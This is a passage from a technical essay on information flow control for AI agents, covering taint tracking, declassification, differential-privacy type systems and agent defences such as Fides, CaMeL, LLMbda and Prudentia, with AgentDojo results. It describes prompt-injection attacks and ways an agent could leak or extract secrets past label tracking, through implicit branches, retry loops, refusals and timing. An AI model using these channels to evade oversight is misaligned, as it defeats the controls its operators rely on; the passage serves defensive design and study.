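if not arrears then flag := true
if not flag then out := true
```

Suppose the tracker updates a variable's label whenever the program assigns to it:

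| Step | She is in arrears | She is not in arrears |
|---|---|---|
| Start | `flag` and `out` are false and public | `flag` and `out` are false and public |
| Test `arrears` | No assignment, so `flag` stays false and public | `flag` becomes true and secret |
| Test `flag` | `out` becomes true and stays public | No assignment, so `out` stays false and public |

In both cases `out` ends up equal to `arrears` but has a public label. When she is in arrears, `flag` carries information because the program did not change it, and there is no assignment to trigger the tracker.

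The type system avoids this leak because it examines both branches. It requires `flag` to be secret, and therefore `out` as well. A run-time tracker can also avoid the leak if every variable's label is fixed in advance. If `flag` is permanently public, for instance, the tracker blocks the assignment inside the secret branch, so `flag` stays false whether or not that branch is taken. If labels can change, Denning suggests that the compiler add an instruction to raise `flag`'s label after the test, whether or not the assignment ran. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found the same flaw in CaMeL, a leading security system for AI agents, half a century after Fenton's example.

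Changing a label can itself reveal information. If a file's label becomes stricter and the agent can no longer open it, the agent may be able to guess what the file now contains.

Some early systems avoided these problems by giving each running program a single label instead of tracking flows inside it. The program could read only data that was allowed to flow to that label, and write only to places that the label was allowed to flow to. This controls both explicit and implicit flows, and it would work even for a language model, whose internal flows nobody can trace reliably. However, the system has to treat everything the program writes as if it depended on the most restricted data the program could read.

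### Why many tools settle for explicit secrecy

Most practical taint trackers ignore branch labels and follow only explicit flows. Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, in *Explicit Secrecy*, define what such a tracker can guarantee. Take one run of a program and keep only the steps that changed data or produced output, leaving out every test. Call the resulting function f. The program satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every run and every starting state s₀,

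output of f on s = output of f on s₀

for every possible starting state s that has the same public values as s₀. In other words, the steps that remain must not reveal anything about the secrets.

The program that sets `priority` passes this test even if it then shows the value to the agent. When Mrs Okafor is in arrears, the remaining steps are "set `priority` to 1 and output it", which would produce 1 for any customer. The definition leaves out the choice of branch, which is what reveals that she is in arrears.

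Explicit secrecy can also reject a program that reveals nothing, so neither it nor noninterference implies the other. For example, a program that outputs `in_arrears` if it equals 0, and outputs 0 otherwise, satisfies noninterference because the agent always sees 0. But the step "output `in_arrears`" would reveal the secret without the test, so the program fails explicit secrecy.

Developers accept the weaker guarantee because implicit flows are hard to track. The tracker would have to account for what the program might have done on paths it did not take, which is especially difficult in languages such as JavaScript. Explicit tracking takes much less work and has found many real vulnerabilities. *We are Family*, by Balliu, Schoepe and Sabelfeld, describes a gap between full information flow control, which has formal guarantees but limited practical impact, and lightweight tainting, which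 is useful for finding bugs but lacks formal assurance. The paper proposes a framework for tools in between.

Whether explicit secrecy is enough depends on who writes the code that handles the secrets. If the company's own programmers write the database tool, explicit tracking will catch mistakes such as copying a customer's address into a reply. Schoepe and colleagues warn that explicit tracking is unsound, especially for malicious code, whose author can choose which flows to exploit. An agent that can run its own scripts on the raw records could use twenty if-statements to copy any account balance under £10,000 to the penny, one binary digit at a time. The agent could also leak information unintentionally, because a script that sorts customers into "urgent" and "routine" according to their debts would create an implicit flow.

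### Declassification and who may authorise it

Full noninterference would rule out statistical databases and many other useful programs. Smith gives the example of a password checker, which reveals a little about the correct password each time it rejects a wrong one. Information flow systems therefore allow declassification, a deliberate exception that lets restricted data pass to a less restricted place.

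Schoepe and colleagues add declassification to explicit secrecy by marking certain steps as releases, the only steps at which an observer's knowledge may grow. In their example, a program logs users' requests, some of which contain passwords. Writing a whole request to the log violates the condition, but the program can declassify a copy without the password and log that, because the log then adds nothing to what the program has already released. An auditor can therefore concentrate on the releases.

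The harder problem is deciding who may create these exceptions. In Perl, any line of code that extracts part of a tainted value by matching it against a pattern can remove the taint, even if the pattern accepts everything. Safety therefore depends on the programmer choosing a sensible pattern. Smith considers declassification statements reasonable when the programmer is neither malicious nor incompetent, but argues that accepting them in untrusted software would make it unclear what the check guarantees, if anything. Volpano and colleagues have a similar concern about a proposed operation that relabels untrusted data as trusted. Adding it to their language would invalidate their theorem, and they find it difficult to say what guarantee would remain.

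Goguen and Meseguer prefer to write the authority into the policy. In one of their examples, a single security officer may change permissions, and the policy is that no one else can use the commands that change permissions to interfere with any user. They consider this safer than exempting a "trusted process" from the rules. Garby and colleagues limit what an exception can do, so that relabelling data as trusted does not also make secret data public.

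The company should not let the agent authorise exceptions for data the agent wants to read. Even a person's approval may not be enough if the agent chooses what the exception applies to. If the billing manager allows the tool to release the average debt of any group of customers, the agent could ask for the average of a group that contains only Mrs Okafor. The manager has to consider every group, and combination of groups, that the agent might choose.

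A noisy count from the database tool is also a declassification, since the tool reads restricted records and returns a number that the agent may see. ε limits how much the count can reveal about any customer, however the agent chooses its groups. A label records only that the answer depends on customer records, so the company also needs a way to calculate ε.

### Types that compute a privacy loss

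Fuzz, a programming language that Reed and Pierce introduced in 2010, has a type system that derives ε from a program's text. It records an expression's sensitivity to each input, where a security type system would give the expression a label such as "high". A function has sensitivity k if changing its input by a distance d changes its output by at most k × d. Fuzz defines the distance between two random outputs as the largest privacy loss between them. A function with random output and sensitivity ε to the database therefore satisfies differential privacy with that ε, so the same rules can track both sensitivity and privacy loss.

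Suppose the agent needs an urgency score for a region, based on the number of complaints (at most 20 per customer) and the number of customers in arrears. A type checker in this style would calculate ε as follows.

1. One customer can change `complaints` by at most 20 and `arrears` by at most 1.
2. The program sets `urgency := complaints + 10 × arrears`, which has a sensitivity of 20 + 10 × 1 = 30.
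3. It releases `urgency` with Laplace noise of scale 300, so ε = 30 ÷ 300 = 0.1.
4. It also releases `arrears` with noise of scale 10, which uses another 1 ÷ 10 = 0.1.
5. The whole program has ε = 0.2.

If the agent changed the weight on arrears from 10 to 50, the sensitivity of `urgency` would rise to 70 and the total ε to about 0.33. The checker would find this without running the program or reading any customer's record.

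A sensitivity of zero to the database amounts to noninterference, as ε = 0 does. Above zero, sensitivities distinguish between programs that a security type system would label the same. For example, x and x + x get the same label, but their sensitivities to x are 1 and 2. Like labels, sensitivities can overstate how much a result depends on the data. Adding up the sensitivity of each use gives x − x a sensitivity of 2 as well, although the result is always zero.

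If the agent wrote its queries in such a language, the checker could verify each query's ε for a privacy filter. Adaptive Fuzz, a 2017 successor, combines type checking with privacy filters in this way. Other successors cover more programs. DFuzz (2013) lets sensitivities depend on values such as the number of times a loop runs, and Duet (2019) supports (ε, δ)-differential privacy.

Abuah, Silence and colleagues (2021) object in *DDUO* that many such languages burden programmers with complex type annotations. Their alternative, DDuo, is a Python library that tracks sensitivities while a program runs. It wraps each sensitive value in an object that shows the value's type and sensitivity but hides the value itself. When the program adds noise, DDuo records the privacy loss in an odometer or filter and returns an ordinary number. The post-processing theorem allows DDuo to stop tracking that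 number.

The problem of the branch not taken also affects sensitivities. Abuah and colleagues describe a program that returns the number of records if there are exactly 10, and 10,000 times the number otherwise. Adding one record changes the result from 10 to 110,000. A tracker that analyzed only the branch for 10 records would report a sensitivity of 1, which would lead to far too little noise. Abuah and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of DDuo, that their method gives a valid upper limit even for programs with such conditions.

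That proof does not make DDuo safe to give to an agent, because DDuo is designed for programmers who make mistakes but do not try to get around the system. Python lets programs inspect their own objects, so a malicious programmer could extract the hidden values. DDuo also does not address leaks through running time. A company could use DDuo to check a database tool that its own staff wrote, but an agent that writes its own queries would need a more restricted language, with no command that reaches the raw records.

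## Tracking labels through an agent built on a language model

A type checker or taint tracker can follow a secret through an ordinary program because each line names the variables it uses. A language model can draw on any part of its context for any word it writes, and nobody can yet say reliably which parts it used. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, concludes that the only safe assumption for now is that an output carries the labels of all the inputs. Under that assumption, the output's label is the join of every label in the context.

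Suppose the company allows only the customer, the support staff and the agent to read each customer's record. The agent reads Mrs Okafor's record to draft her reply, then Mr Hughes's record to draft his. From then on, only the support staff and the agent may read anything the model writes. The agent cannot send Mr Hughes his reply, even if the reply draws only on his record. If the agent saves a note, the note carries the same label into the next session and restricts everything the model writes in that session. The position paper calls this label explosion. Eventually every piece of data carries every label, and the labels no longer help anyone decide where data may be sent.

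The broad label is right about the agent, which has read both records, though it may be wrong about the reply. A designer can reduce what the agent knows by keeping restricted data out of the context or removing it after use. Estimating which inputs influenced an output and dropping the other labels lets the agent send the reply to Mr Hughes, but the agent still knows about Mrs Okafor.

### How Fides hides results

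Fides, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft in 2025, keeps restricted data out of the language model's context. Each label records who may read the data and whether the data are trusted. Anything computed from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. If the manager asked for a summary of the three newest complaints, Fides would work as follows.

1. The program that runs the agent loop labels the manager's request trusted and public. It passes the request to the planning model, which chooses the agent's actions.
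2. The model asks to read the three newest emails. Its request gets the join of the labels in the context, so it is also trusted and public.
3. The program checks the request against the company's policy and runs the email tool.
4. The tool returns the emails with a label on each part. The dates are trusted, but the subjects and bodies are not, because outsiders wrote them.
5. The program puts the dates into the context. The subjects and bodies would raise the context's label, so the program stores them in variables and shows the model only the variables' names.
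6. The model asks for a summary of those variables. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the emails and writes one. The program stores the summary in a new variable, with the join of the emails' labels.
7. The model asks to send the summary to the manager. The program replaces the variable's name with the summary, checks the policy again and sends the message.

The policy has two main rules. The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision came from a trusted context, so that instructions planted in an email cannot trigger it. The agent may send data only to people allowed to read it. A company can relax the rules for part of an action. In step 7, for example, the choice of recipient has to be trusted, but the text of the summary does not.

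The planning model can also call a tool that reveals a variable's contents. The label on those contents then joins the context's label, and the policy may block some of the agent's later actions.

Hiding a result limits what the planning model learns, while the policy check limits only what it may do afterwards. Fides does not enforce the limit on learning, because the model can reveal any hidden variable, though doing so restricts its later actions. A company that wanted to keep information from the agent would have to remove the tool that reveals variables or add a policy restricting its use.

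The published tests also hid data only when it was untrusted, although the design can hide confidential data too. With the tested settings, a director's confidential memo about closing the Leeds office would go straight into the context, because its author is trusted.

When the program hides a value, the model still receives the data around it. In the example, this includes the fact that three emails came back and when they arrived. In one test, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The program hid the transactions' subject lines but showed their dates and amounts. The model treated a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without reading the subject line.

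Costa and colleagues prove only explicit secrecy for Fides, so someone who watches the sequence of tool calls may still infer something about the hidden data. They consider full noninterference too restrictive because it would essentially stop the agent from taking any publicly visible action after a tool reads something secret.

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts, and 36 goals for attackers who plant instructions in the data. The table gives results for agents built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The completion rates are for runs without attacks.

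| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Reads everything, policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| Variables only, policy checks | 48.0% | 44.0% | 56.3% | 35.2% | 0 |
| Full Fides, policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The second row shows label explosion. Once the agent has read one untrusted email, the policy blocks many of the actions it needs. Hiding results recovers some of the lost performance. Full Fides completes 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the agent that reads everything under the same checks. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the advantage was 16 points, mainly because o1 used the variables better.

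No attacks succeeded, partly because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company cannot know in advance which fields attackers will use, so it would have to mark more of its data as untrusted, and its agents would probably finish fewer tasks.

The third row is the most relevant for a company that wants to limit what the agent knows. That agent has no tool for revealing variables and no quarantined model, so its planning model never reads the hidden data. No attack succeeded against it, even when the researchers turned off the policy checks. Its completion rates somewhat overstate its ability, because it sometimes guessed correctly and some tasks counted as complete when it did nothing.

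Costa and colleagues also classified the tasks by what an ideal planner would need to read. Their percentages work out to 26 tasks in which no model has to read the untrusted data, 51 in which a quarantined model can do all the reading, and 20 in which the planning model's next step depends on the data's contents. The planning model therefore does not need to read the untrusted data in about four-fifths of the tasks. That share is 95% for the office tasks but just under 60% for banking and Slack, where users often ask the agent to follow instructions in a file or on a web page.

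By 2026 a version of Fides was available for Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* as a Jupyter notebook, a document that mixes text with runnable code. They left Fides out of their comparison of defences, partly because they could not connect the notebook to their benchmark.

### Planning before reading in CaMeL

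*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, presents CaMeL, which keeps the planning model further from the data than Fides does. The planning model writes a complete program from the user's request. An interpreter then runs the program, tracks the labels of its values and checks a policy before each sensitive tool call. Like Fides, CaMeL uses a quarantined model to handle text that the planning model should not see.

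The program can contain branches, such as "if the account is in arrears, send a reminder", so the agent can act on Mrs Okafor's arrears without revealing them to the planning model. But the planning model cannot read a result and then add a new step. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) identify this in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* as the main difference from Fides, in which the planning model can reveal a variable and continue from there.

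If a program fails, CaMeL sends the error message back to the planning model so it can try again. Error messages can contain data, so CaMeL censors them, but Garby and colleagues point out that the censoring has no formal guarantee.

They also criticise both systems more broadly. Label tracking protects only the data it covers, and parts of a real agent usually run outside it. CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is sound, and besides the problem of the branch not taken, they found that inserting an untrusted value into text made the result count as trusted. The deliberate exceptions in Fides are hard to audit because a single run doesn't show whether a value that passed the policy was harmless or a leak. Both architectures also fix a single way of dividing work between models.

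### Conversations that forget in LLMbda

Garby and colleagues propose an alternative, LLMbda, a small programming language in which the developer decides how to divide the work. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation with the model. The conversation's label is the join of the labels of all the messages the program has sent to it. Two commands let the program lower that label.

The first, `fork`, makes a temporary copy of the conversation, uses it for some piece of work and then discards it. The original conversation continues as if the work had never happened, with its old label. Only the value that the fork returns carries the higher label. With forks, the agent could write its replies to customers like this:

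| Step | Who may read the current conversation |
|---|---|
| The main conversation contains only the manager's request | anyone |
| A fork reads Mrs Okafor's record and drafts her reply | Mrs Okafor, support staff, agent |
| The program sends the reply and discards the fork | anyone |
| A new fork reads Mr Hughes's record and drafts his reply | Mr Hughes, support staff, agent |
| The program sends the reply and discards the fork | anyone |

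Both replies can go out, because each fork has read only one customer's record.

The second command, `clear`, empties the conversation. The conversation's label then drops to the label of the branch that the program is in. Nobody has to grant an exception, because the restricted text is no longer there. Any copy that the program kept in a variable keeps its label, and would raise the conversation's label again if the program sent it back. To build a quarantined model, a program can fork the conversation, clear the fork, and have the model read the restricted text there.

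The language stops a program that tries to add a message to a public conversation inside a branch that depends on a secret. Otherwise, a missing message could reveal that Mrs Okafor had paid.

Garby and colleagues prove a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including programs that ask a model to write code and then run it. Take two starting points that differ only in data an observer may not see. Let μ(r) and ν(r) be the probabilities that the program finishes with the visible result r from each of them. They may add up to less than 1, because a program can run forever or stop at a failed check. The theorem states that some set of probabilities ω exists, adding up to at most 1, for which

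μ(r) ≤ ω(r) and ν(r) ≤ ω(r) for every visible result r.

If the program always finishes, μ and ν both add up to 1, so both must equal ω. The secret then makes no difference to the probability of any visible result. If the program sometimes fails to finish, the difference between μ and ν can be at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. (The difference here is half the sum of |μ(r) − ν(r)| over all results.)

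That exception can matter. Suppose a program randomly picks "yes" or "no" as its answer to whether Mrs Okafor is in arrears, outputs the pick if it is correct, and otherwise never finishes. It outputs "yes" half the time if she is in arrears and "no" half the time if she isn't. Setting ω to 1/2 for each answer satisfies the theorem, yet any answer that appears is correct. Each answer's probability differs by 1/2 between the two cases, which is exactly the limit because the program fails to finish half the time in both.

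Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the theorem. The interpreter that the theorem describes is also the program that calls the model, so the proof applies to the code that runs.

The designers aimed to keep secrets from outsiders, but the theorem also covers what the model reads, because the visible result includes the text of any conversation the observer may see. If the main conversation still has a public label at the end, the customers' records cannot have influenced its text, apart from the exception for programs that do not finish. A company could therefore use the theorem to limit what the model can learn in the agent's main conversation. This would not limit what the model learned in training, since the theorem treats the model as a fixed rule that assigns probabilities to responses.

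### LLMbda on the banking tasks

Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called Randori in LLMbda for AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. Randori's model, like CaMeL's planning model, writes a program before any real tool runs. Randori first tests the program on an artificial bank account to find mistakes. The error messages contain nothing confidential, so they do not raise the conversation's label. Only a program that passes this test runs on the real account. The customer service company could do the same with a database of invented customers, so that the planning model could debug its queries without learning anything about real customers.

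Randori's planning model may also write exceptions into its program that treat particular untrusted values as trusted. Without them, it could not carry out a request such as "pay the bill in this file". The researchers ran each task three times without attacks, and also reran CaMeL. Two models took part in the tests of both systems:

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Randori, exceptions allowed | 75.0% | 64.6% |
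| Randori, no exceptions | not tested | 54.2% |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Randori always checks labels, yet it completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks. With 16 tasks, the margins of error are around 20 percentage points, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. Randori also enforces only some of CaMeL's policies. The second row shows that some of its advantage over CaMeL with policy checks comes from the exceptions.

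Across three models, Randori resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent had made an exception for that file. When the researchers removed its power to make exceptions, the attack failed. In about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call that would never appear in a program for the user's task. Planning before reading was enough to stop those attacks, so resisting them is not evidence for the labels.

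### Guessing which inputs mattered

Other researchers let the model read everything and try to narrow the label on what it writes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests estimating how much information an output carries about each input, removing inputs to see whether the output changes, or tracing the flow of information through the model's internal workings.

Siddiqui and colleagues introduced an influence-based method in 2024. As Costa and colleagues describe it, the method looks for the messages that influenced the model's response, then has the model regenerate the response from those messages alone. The new response is about as useful and can carry a less restrictive label. If the agent has read both customers' records and drafts a reply to Mr Hughes, the method can regenerate the reply without Mrs Okafor's record.

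The new reply comes from a context without Mrs Okafor's record, so the narrower label is mostly justified. But the choice of which messages to keep came from an analysis of the full context, so it could reveal a little about what the program dropped. The agent also keeps access to the record unless the program removes it from the history as well.

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, look for influence after the agent has finished. Their auditing tool, NeuroTaint, reads the agent's log and builds a graph that links each source to the tool calls and saved notes that followed it. It stores labels alongside the notes, so the links survive from one session to the next. For each sensitive action, such as sending an email, it then looks for signs of each earlier source:

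1. It searches the email for a random code that it attached to the source when the agent read it.
2. It looks for wording that the source and the email share.
3. It compares their meanings, using numerical representations of the text.
4. It splits long sources into pieces and compares each piece with the email.
5. If it has found nothing, it asks a language model whether the agent would still have sent this email if the source had contained something neutral.

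Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios that they wrote themselves for 20 real agent frameworks. Information from the source influenced the sensitive action in 200 of the scenarios. NeuroTaint found 187 of those cases and raised 16 false alarms. Fides, the baseline, found 108 and raised 106 false alarms. Fides tends to treat any path from source to action as influence, so it will raise many false alarms when judged by actual influence. It also flagged nothing in four of the frameworks, which account for 40 of its 92 misses, so some of the gap may come from how the researchers connected Fides to those frameworks.

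NeuroTaint missed most often when the agent had paraphrased a source several times. It found 75 of 85 cases where only the source's meaning survived, and 37 of 40 where the source changed the agent's decision without appearing in the action. Because it misses some cases, it is useful for an investigation but cannot guarantee that an action was free of a secret.

NeuroTaint gives a verdict only when the agent takes a sensitive action. If the agent reads Mrs Okafor's record on Monday and does nothing with it, there is no verdict, although the agent may remember the record and use it on Thursday. The graph is a better record of what the agent knows than the verdicts are, because it also shows what the agent read and which notes came from which sources.

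Shim and colleagues tested using a separate model to decide whether a message may go out. Their system, FlowSeal, lets a personal agent read its owner's private records. Ordinary code intercepts every message to someone the owner has not approved and passes it, along with the records, to an isolated model, which answers "safe" or "blocked". The researchers also tested replacing this model's answer with a fixed one. The leak rates below are the share of sensitive items that one kind of attack extracted.

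| Isolated model's answer | Sensitive items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Its own judgement | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Always "blocked" | 1.3% | 0% |
| Always "safe" | 24.9% | 79.4% |

The agent completed no tasks when it had to treat every message as if it contained the private records, partly because no recipient in these tests had approval and the owners ignored all requests for it. Still, the result shows why designers who let an agent read everything need a more precise test than the context's label.

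With this finer test, FlowSeal's guarantee holds only when the isolated model judges correctly, and up to 3.3% of the sensitive items leaked across all the attacks. The test can also be too strict. When owners agreed to share something, the requester received only 33% of it, compared with 61% to 86% under other defences. FlowSeal also does not reduce the information available to the agent, and it adds a second model that reads the private records.

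### A planner that knows its own label

In most of these systems, the planning model isn't given the labels, so it may reveal a variable it doesn't need, and the policy then blocks its next action. Kolluri and colleagues built a version of Fides, called Prudentia, that gives the model its context's current label and the policy for each tool. Before revealing a variable, the model is supposed to write down why it needs the contents and what it will do next. Prudentia does this through instructions and examples in the prompt, without training the model.

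The model can also ask a person to vouch for a variable's contents before it reads them. Suppose a trusted colleague emails the agent a list of ten jobs. If the agent reads the email without asking, its context becomes untrusted and a person has to approve each job. Having a person vouch for the email first reduces the ten approvals to one.

On AgentDojo, with OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without any human approval, compared with 50.1% for Fides. An agent that read everything and asked permission for every consequential action completed 24.3%. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19 approvals across the benchmark and Fides needed 37, though Fides completed slightly more tasks (75.7% versus 73.2%). On web-browsing tasks that never required the agent to read untrusted posts, Prudentia needed no approvals, and no attack succeeded.

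This is the closest any of these systems comes to an agent that avoids learning what it doesn't need. Reading data restricts what the agent can do afterwards, and the planning model takes that into account. But this works only while the model tries to keep those actions available. If an agent's goal were to learn a secret and it had no immediate use for its tools, the restriction would do little to discourage it from reading the secret.

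Prudentia would also defeat a limit on knowledge, because if the model reveals one variable without asking a person to vouch for it, the program reveals all the others. This makes sense when the only concern is hijacking, because the context is already untrusted and more untrusted text cannot raise its label. But if the variables held the records of a thousand customers, an agent that needed one record would read them all. Human approval can also increase the agent's knowledge, since a person who vouches for an email also lets the planning model read it.

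### Applying the labels to the agent's own knowledge

A company that wants to limit what its agent knows would have to apply the policy check to queries to the planning model. Fides checks tool calls instead because its designers treat those queries as harmless, but Costa and colleagues note that the program could check the queries as well. It would then pass the history to the model only if the company allows the agent to read everything in it. If the history included the disciplinary note that only the manager may read, the program would hide the note before passing the history on.

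The check could also depend on combinations, such as the email and the query result that together suggest Mrs Okafor is in arrears. Costa and colleagues say their program could easily be extended to apply rules to the whole labelled history. One such rule could let the agent read either item but hide the other while the first is still in the context. With forks, the agent could use both in separate conversations. The rule would also have to cover saved notes, or the agent could write down the email's contents and read the note alongside the query result.

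The company must also decide whether the quarantined model counts as part of the agent. In 71 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks, some model has to read the untrusted data. If the quarantined model loses its context after each query, the agent keeps only the information in the answers sent to the planning model. This no longer holds if the two models share a memory, or if the developer later trains the planning model on the quarantined model's transcripts.

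The planning model also can't be part of the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must work correctly for its guarantee to hold. Costa and colleagues trust the model because they are defending it against outsiders. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as a potential attacker and trusts only the labels, the code that spreads and enforces them, and the system underneath. That is the right assumption when the agent is the observer. The hidden variables must be stored where the agent's tools cannot reach them, since an agent that can run commands on the same machine might open the file that contains them.

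If the company wants a record of what the agent has read, it also needs labels that list sources. Labels that list permitted readers shrink as the agent reads more, but they soon stop changing. After two customers' records, only the support staff and the agent may read the context, and the same is true after two thousand. A label that lists sources would grow with every record. If the agent wrote its ten replies in a single context, the last label would name all ten customers. With a separate fork for each reply, each label in the log would name only one customer, so an auditor could see that the model never had two customers' records in its context at once.

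## Limiting the number of bits an answer can carry

A label that names Mrs Okafor's record is the same whether the agent has read her whole file or only the word "yes". The company can limit how much of the file reaches the agent by restricting the set of possible answers. This works without adding noise, and the company doesn't need to know what the agent believed beforehand.

### Min-capacity

Min-capacity is the largest min-entropy leakage that a channel allows under any prior. Mestel uses a formula for it that Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi proved:

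min-capacity = log₂ Σ_y max_x P(y | x),

where x is a possible value of the secret and y is a possible output. In other words, take the largest entry in each column of the channel table, add these entries up and take the logarithm. In the earlier table with secrets A, B and C, the largest entries are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. They add up to 2, so the capacity is 1 bit.

To see why the agent's beliefs don't matter, suppose its best guess beforehand is right with probability p, so it gives no value of the secret a probability higher than p. The chance that it sees output y and guesses correctly is at most p times the largest entry in column y. Over all outputs, its chance of guessing correctly is at most p times the sum of the largest entries from each column. It reaches that limit when all values of the secret are equally likely.

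If the tool gives exact answers, every entry in the table is 0 or 1, and the capacity is log₂ of the number of possible answers. Noise can lower the capacity further.

| Answer | Possible answers | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| Yes or no, with randomised response at ε = 1 | 2 | 0.55 bits |
| A credit grade from 1 to 8 | 8 | 3 bits |
| An exact count of a million customers | 1,000,001 | about 20 bits |
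| 500 characters of free text | 95⁵⁰⁰, with 95 printable characters | about 3,285 bits |

The limit also covers secrets that are only related to the data. Mestel shows that an answer can leak no more about any such secret than the capacity, however closely the secret and the data are related. A privacy budget doesn't guarantee this, as in the example of the building where one landlord pays all the bills. But, as with pointwise maximal leakage, the limit gives little protection to a secret that is easy to guess, since one bit can turn a 50% suspicion into certainty.

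### Short answers in Fides

Labels in Fides can include an answer's type, and Costa and colleagues rank the types by how much information they can carry. A yes-or-no answer ranks below a choice from a fixed list, which ranks below free text. A policy can then let the agent act on a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email but not on free text from the same email.

Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. Fides would proceed as follows.

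1. The program stores the emails in variables.
2. The planning model asks the quarantined model whether the emails contain a meeting request, and specifies a yes-or-no answer. The program enforces this by constrained decoding, which blocks any output that does not fit the specified format.
3. The planning model reveals the answer.
4. If the answer is yes, the planning model asks the quarantined model to extract the date, time and participants. The program stores these details in another variable.
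5. The planning model passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

The quarantined model's replies give the planning model only one bit about the contents of the emails. If the planning model had instead asked for a choice between scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply and forwarding the email, the answer could have carried up to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

Costa and colleagues designed these types to stop prompt injection, since an attacker can hardly fit an instruction into a yes or no. A company that wants to limit what the agent learns would need stricter rules, because the planning model chooses both the question and the format of the answer, and could ask for a choice from a list of a million names. The labels also don't record the number of answers, so combining twenty yes-or-no labels still gives a yes-or-no label.

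The published tests do not measure how useful short answers would be. Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of the agent they evaluated because most AgentDojo tasks did not need it. The 20 tasks in which the planner's next step depends on the data would have been the natural place to try it.

### Twenty questions

Suppose one of 1,048,576 customers has sent an anonymous complaint, and the agent is trying to identify the sender. It may ask only yes-or-no questions about them, such as "Is their customer number in the first half of the list?"

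| Exact answers received | Customers who could still be the sender |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 |
| 1 | 524,288 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1 |

Each answer halves the number of candidates, so twenty answers are enough. The agent can't do better by choosing each question after reading the previous answer. Mestel proves that the capacity of a deterministic system is log₂ of the number of different results the observer could see under its most revealing strategy. Twenty yes-or-no answers can form at most 2²⁰ different sequences, so their capacity is at most 20 bits.

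Some repeated questions reveal much less. If the agent asks every day whether Mrs Okafor has paid a particular bill, the answer can change from no to yes only once. After 30 days there are 31 possible sequences of answers, so the 30 answers together carry at most about 5 bits. After a year the limit is about 8.5 bits. If the answer could change freely from day to day, a year of answers could carry 365 bits.

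Mestel proves that in a deterministic system with a finite number of internal states, the capacity grows either only logarithmically with time or in proportion to time. An efficient algorithm can determine which. A company could use the algorithm to decide which simple tools the agent may query indefinitely, though an ordinary database would probably be too complex to model this way.

### Refusals, failures and retries

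A tool that is supposed to answer yes or no may also refuse or fail to finish. If the agent can tell when this happens, there are three possible outcomes, and each question can reveal up to 1.58 bits. If the secret can determine which of the three outcomes occurs, thirteen questions could be enough to find the sender of the complaint, since 3¹³ is about 1.6 million.

Many noninterference guarantees, including the one for LLMbda, allow leaks through this channel. Cecchetti (2025) describes such guarantees as the most popular in *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage*. *Generalizing Permissive-Upgrade in Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* (2015) puts the tolerated leak at one bit for an observer who sees only the final result, even when the security monitor stopped the program. The leak can be larger if the program produces output as it runs. For example, a tool might print the number of each month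 as it checks Mrs Okafor's payments, then crash at the first payment she missed, so the last number printed reveals the month.

A one-bit leak becomes serious if the agent can keep trying. Garby and colleagues found this problem in CaMeL, which tracks labels inside a retry loop but does not track the loop itself. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can reveal one bit, so a program that keeps retrying can eventually extract the whole secret. Cecchetti objects that earlier methods for controlling such leaks could not restrict who influences the leaks, which matters here because the agent decides what to try next.

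The company can close part of this channel by returning "no" whenever the tool fails, though some of those answers will be wrong. It should also return every answer after the same delay. If a yes or no could arrive in any of 60 distinguishable seconds, it could carry up to log₂ 120 bits, or about 6.9.

### Adding up the bits

A limit on each answer is useful only if the company can also limit the total. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2016) sets out when capacities can be added. The joint capacity of two answers is exactly the sum of their capacities if they concern separate secrets, and at most the sum if they concern the same secret. Both results assume that any noise in one answer is independent of the noise in the other.

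When several answers concern the same secret, their total capacity can be well below the sum of their individual capacities. Suppose a tool tells the agent whether Mrs Okafor is in arrears and is right 90% of the time. One answer has a capacity of log₂ 1.8, or about 0.85 bits, and two answers together have the same capacity. If the two agree, the agent makes the same guess it would have made after one, and if they disagree, they cancel out.

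Adding the leakages for one prior, however, can give a total that is too low. Suppose the agent is already 90% sure that Mrs Okafor has paid. After one answer from the same tool, its best guess is still right 90% of the time, so the leakage is zero. After two answers, its best guess is right 97.2% of the time. Adding the two separate leakages would give zero, so a running total should use capacities.

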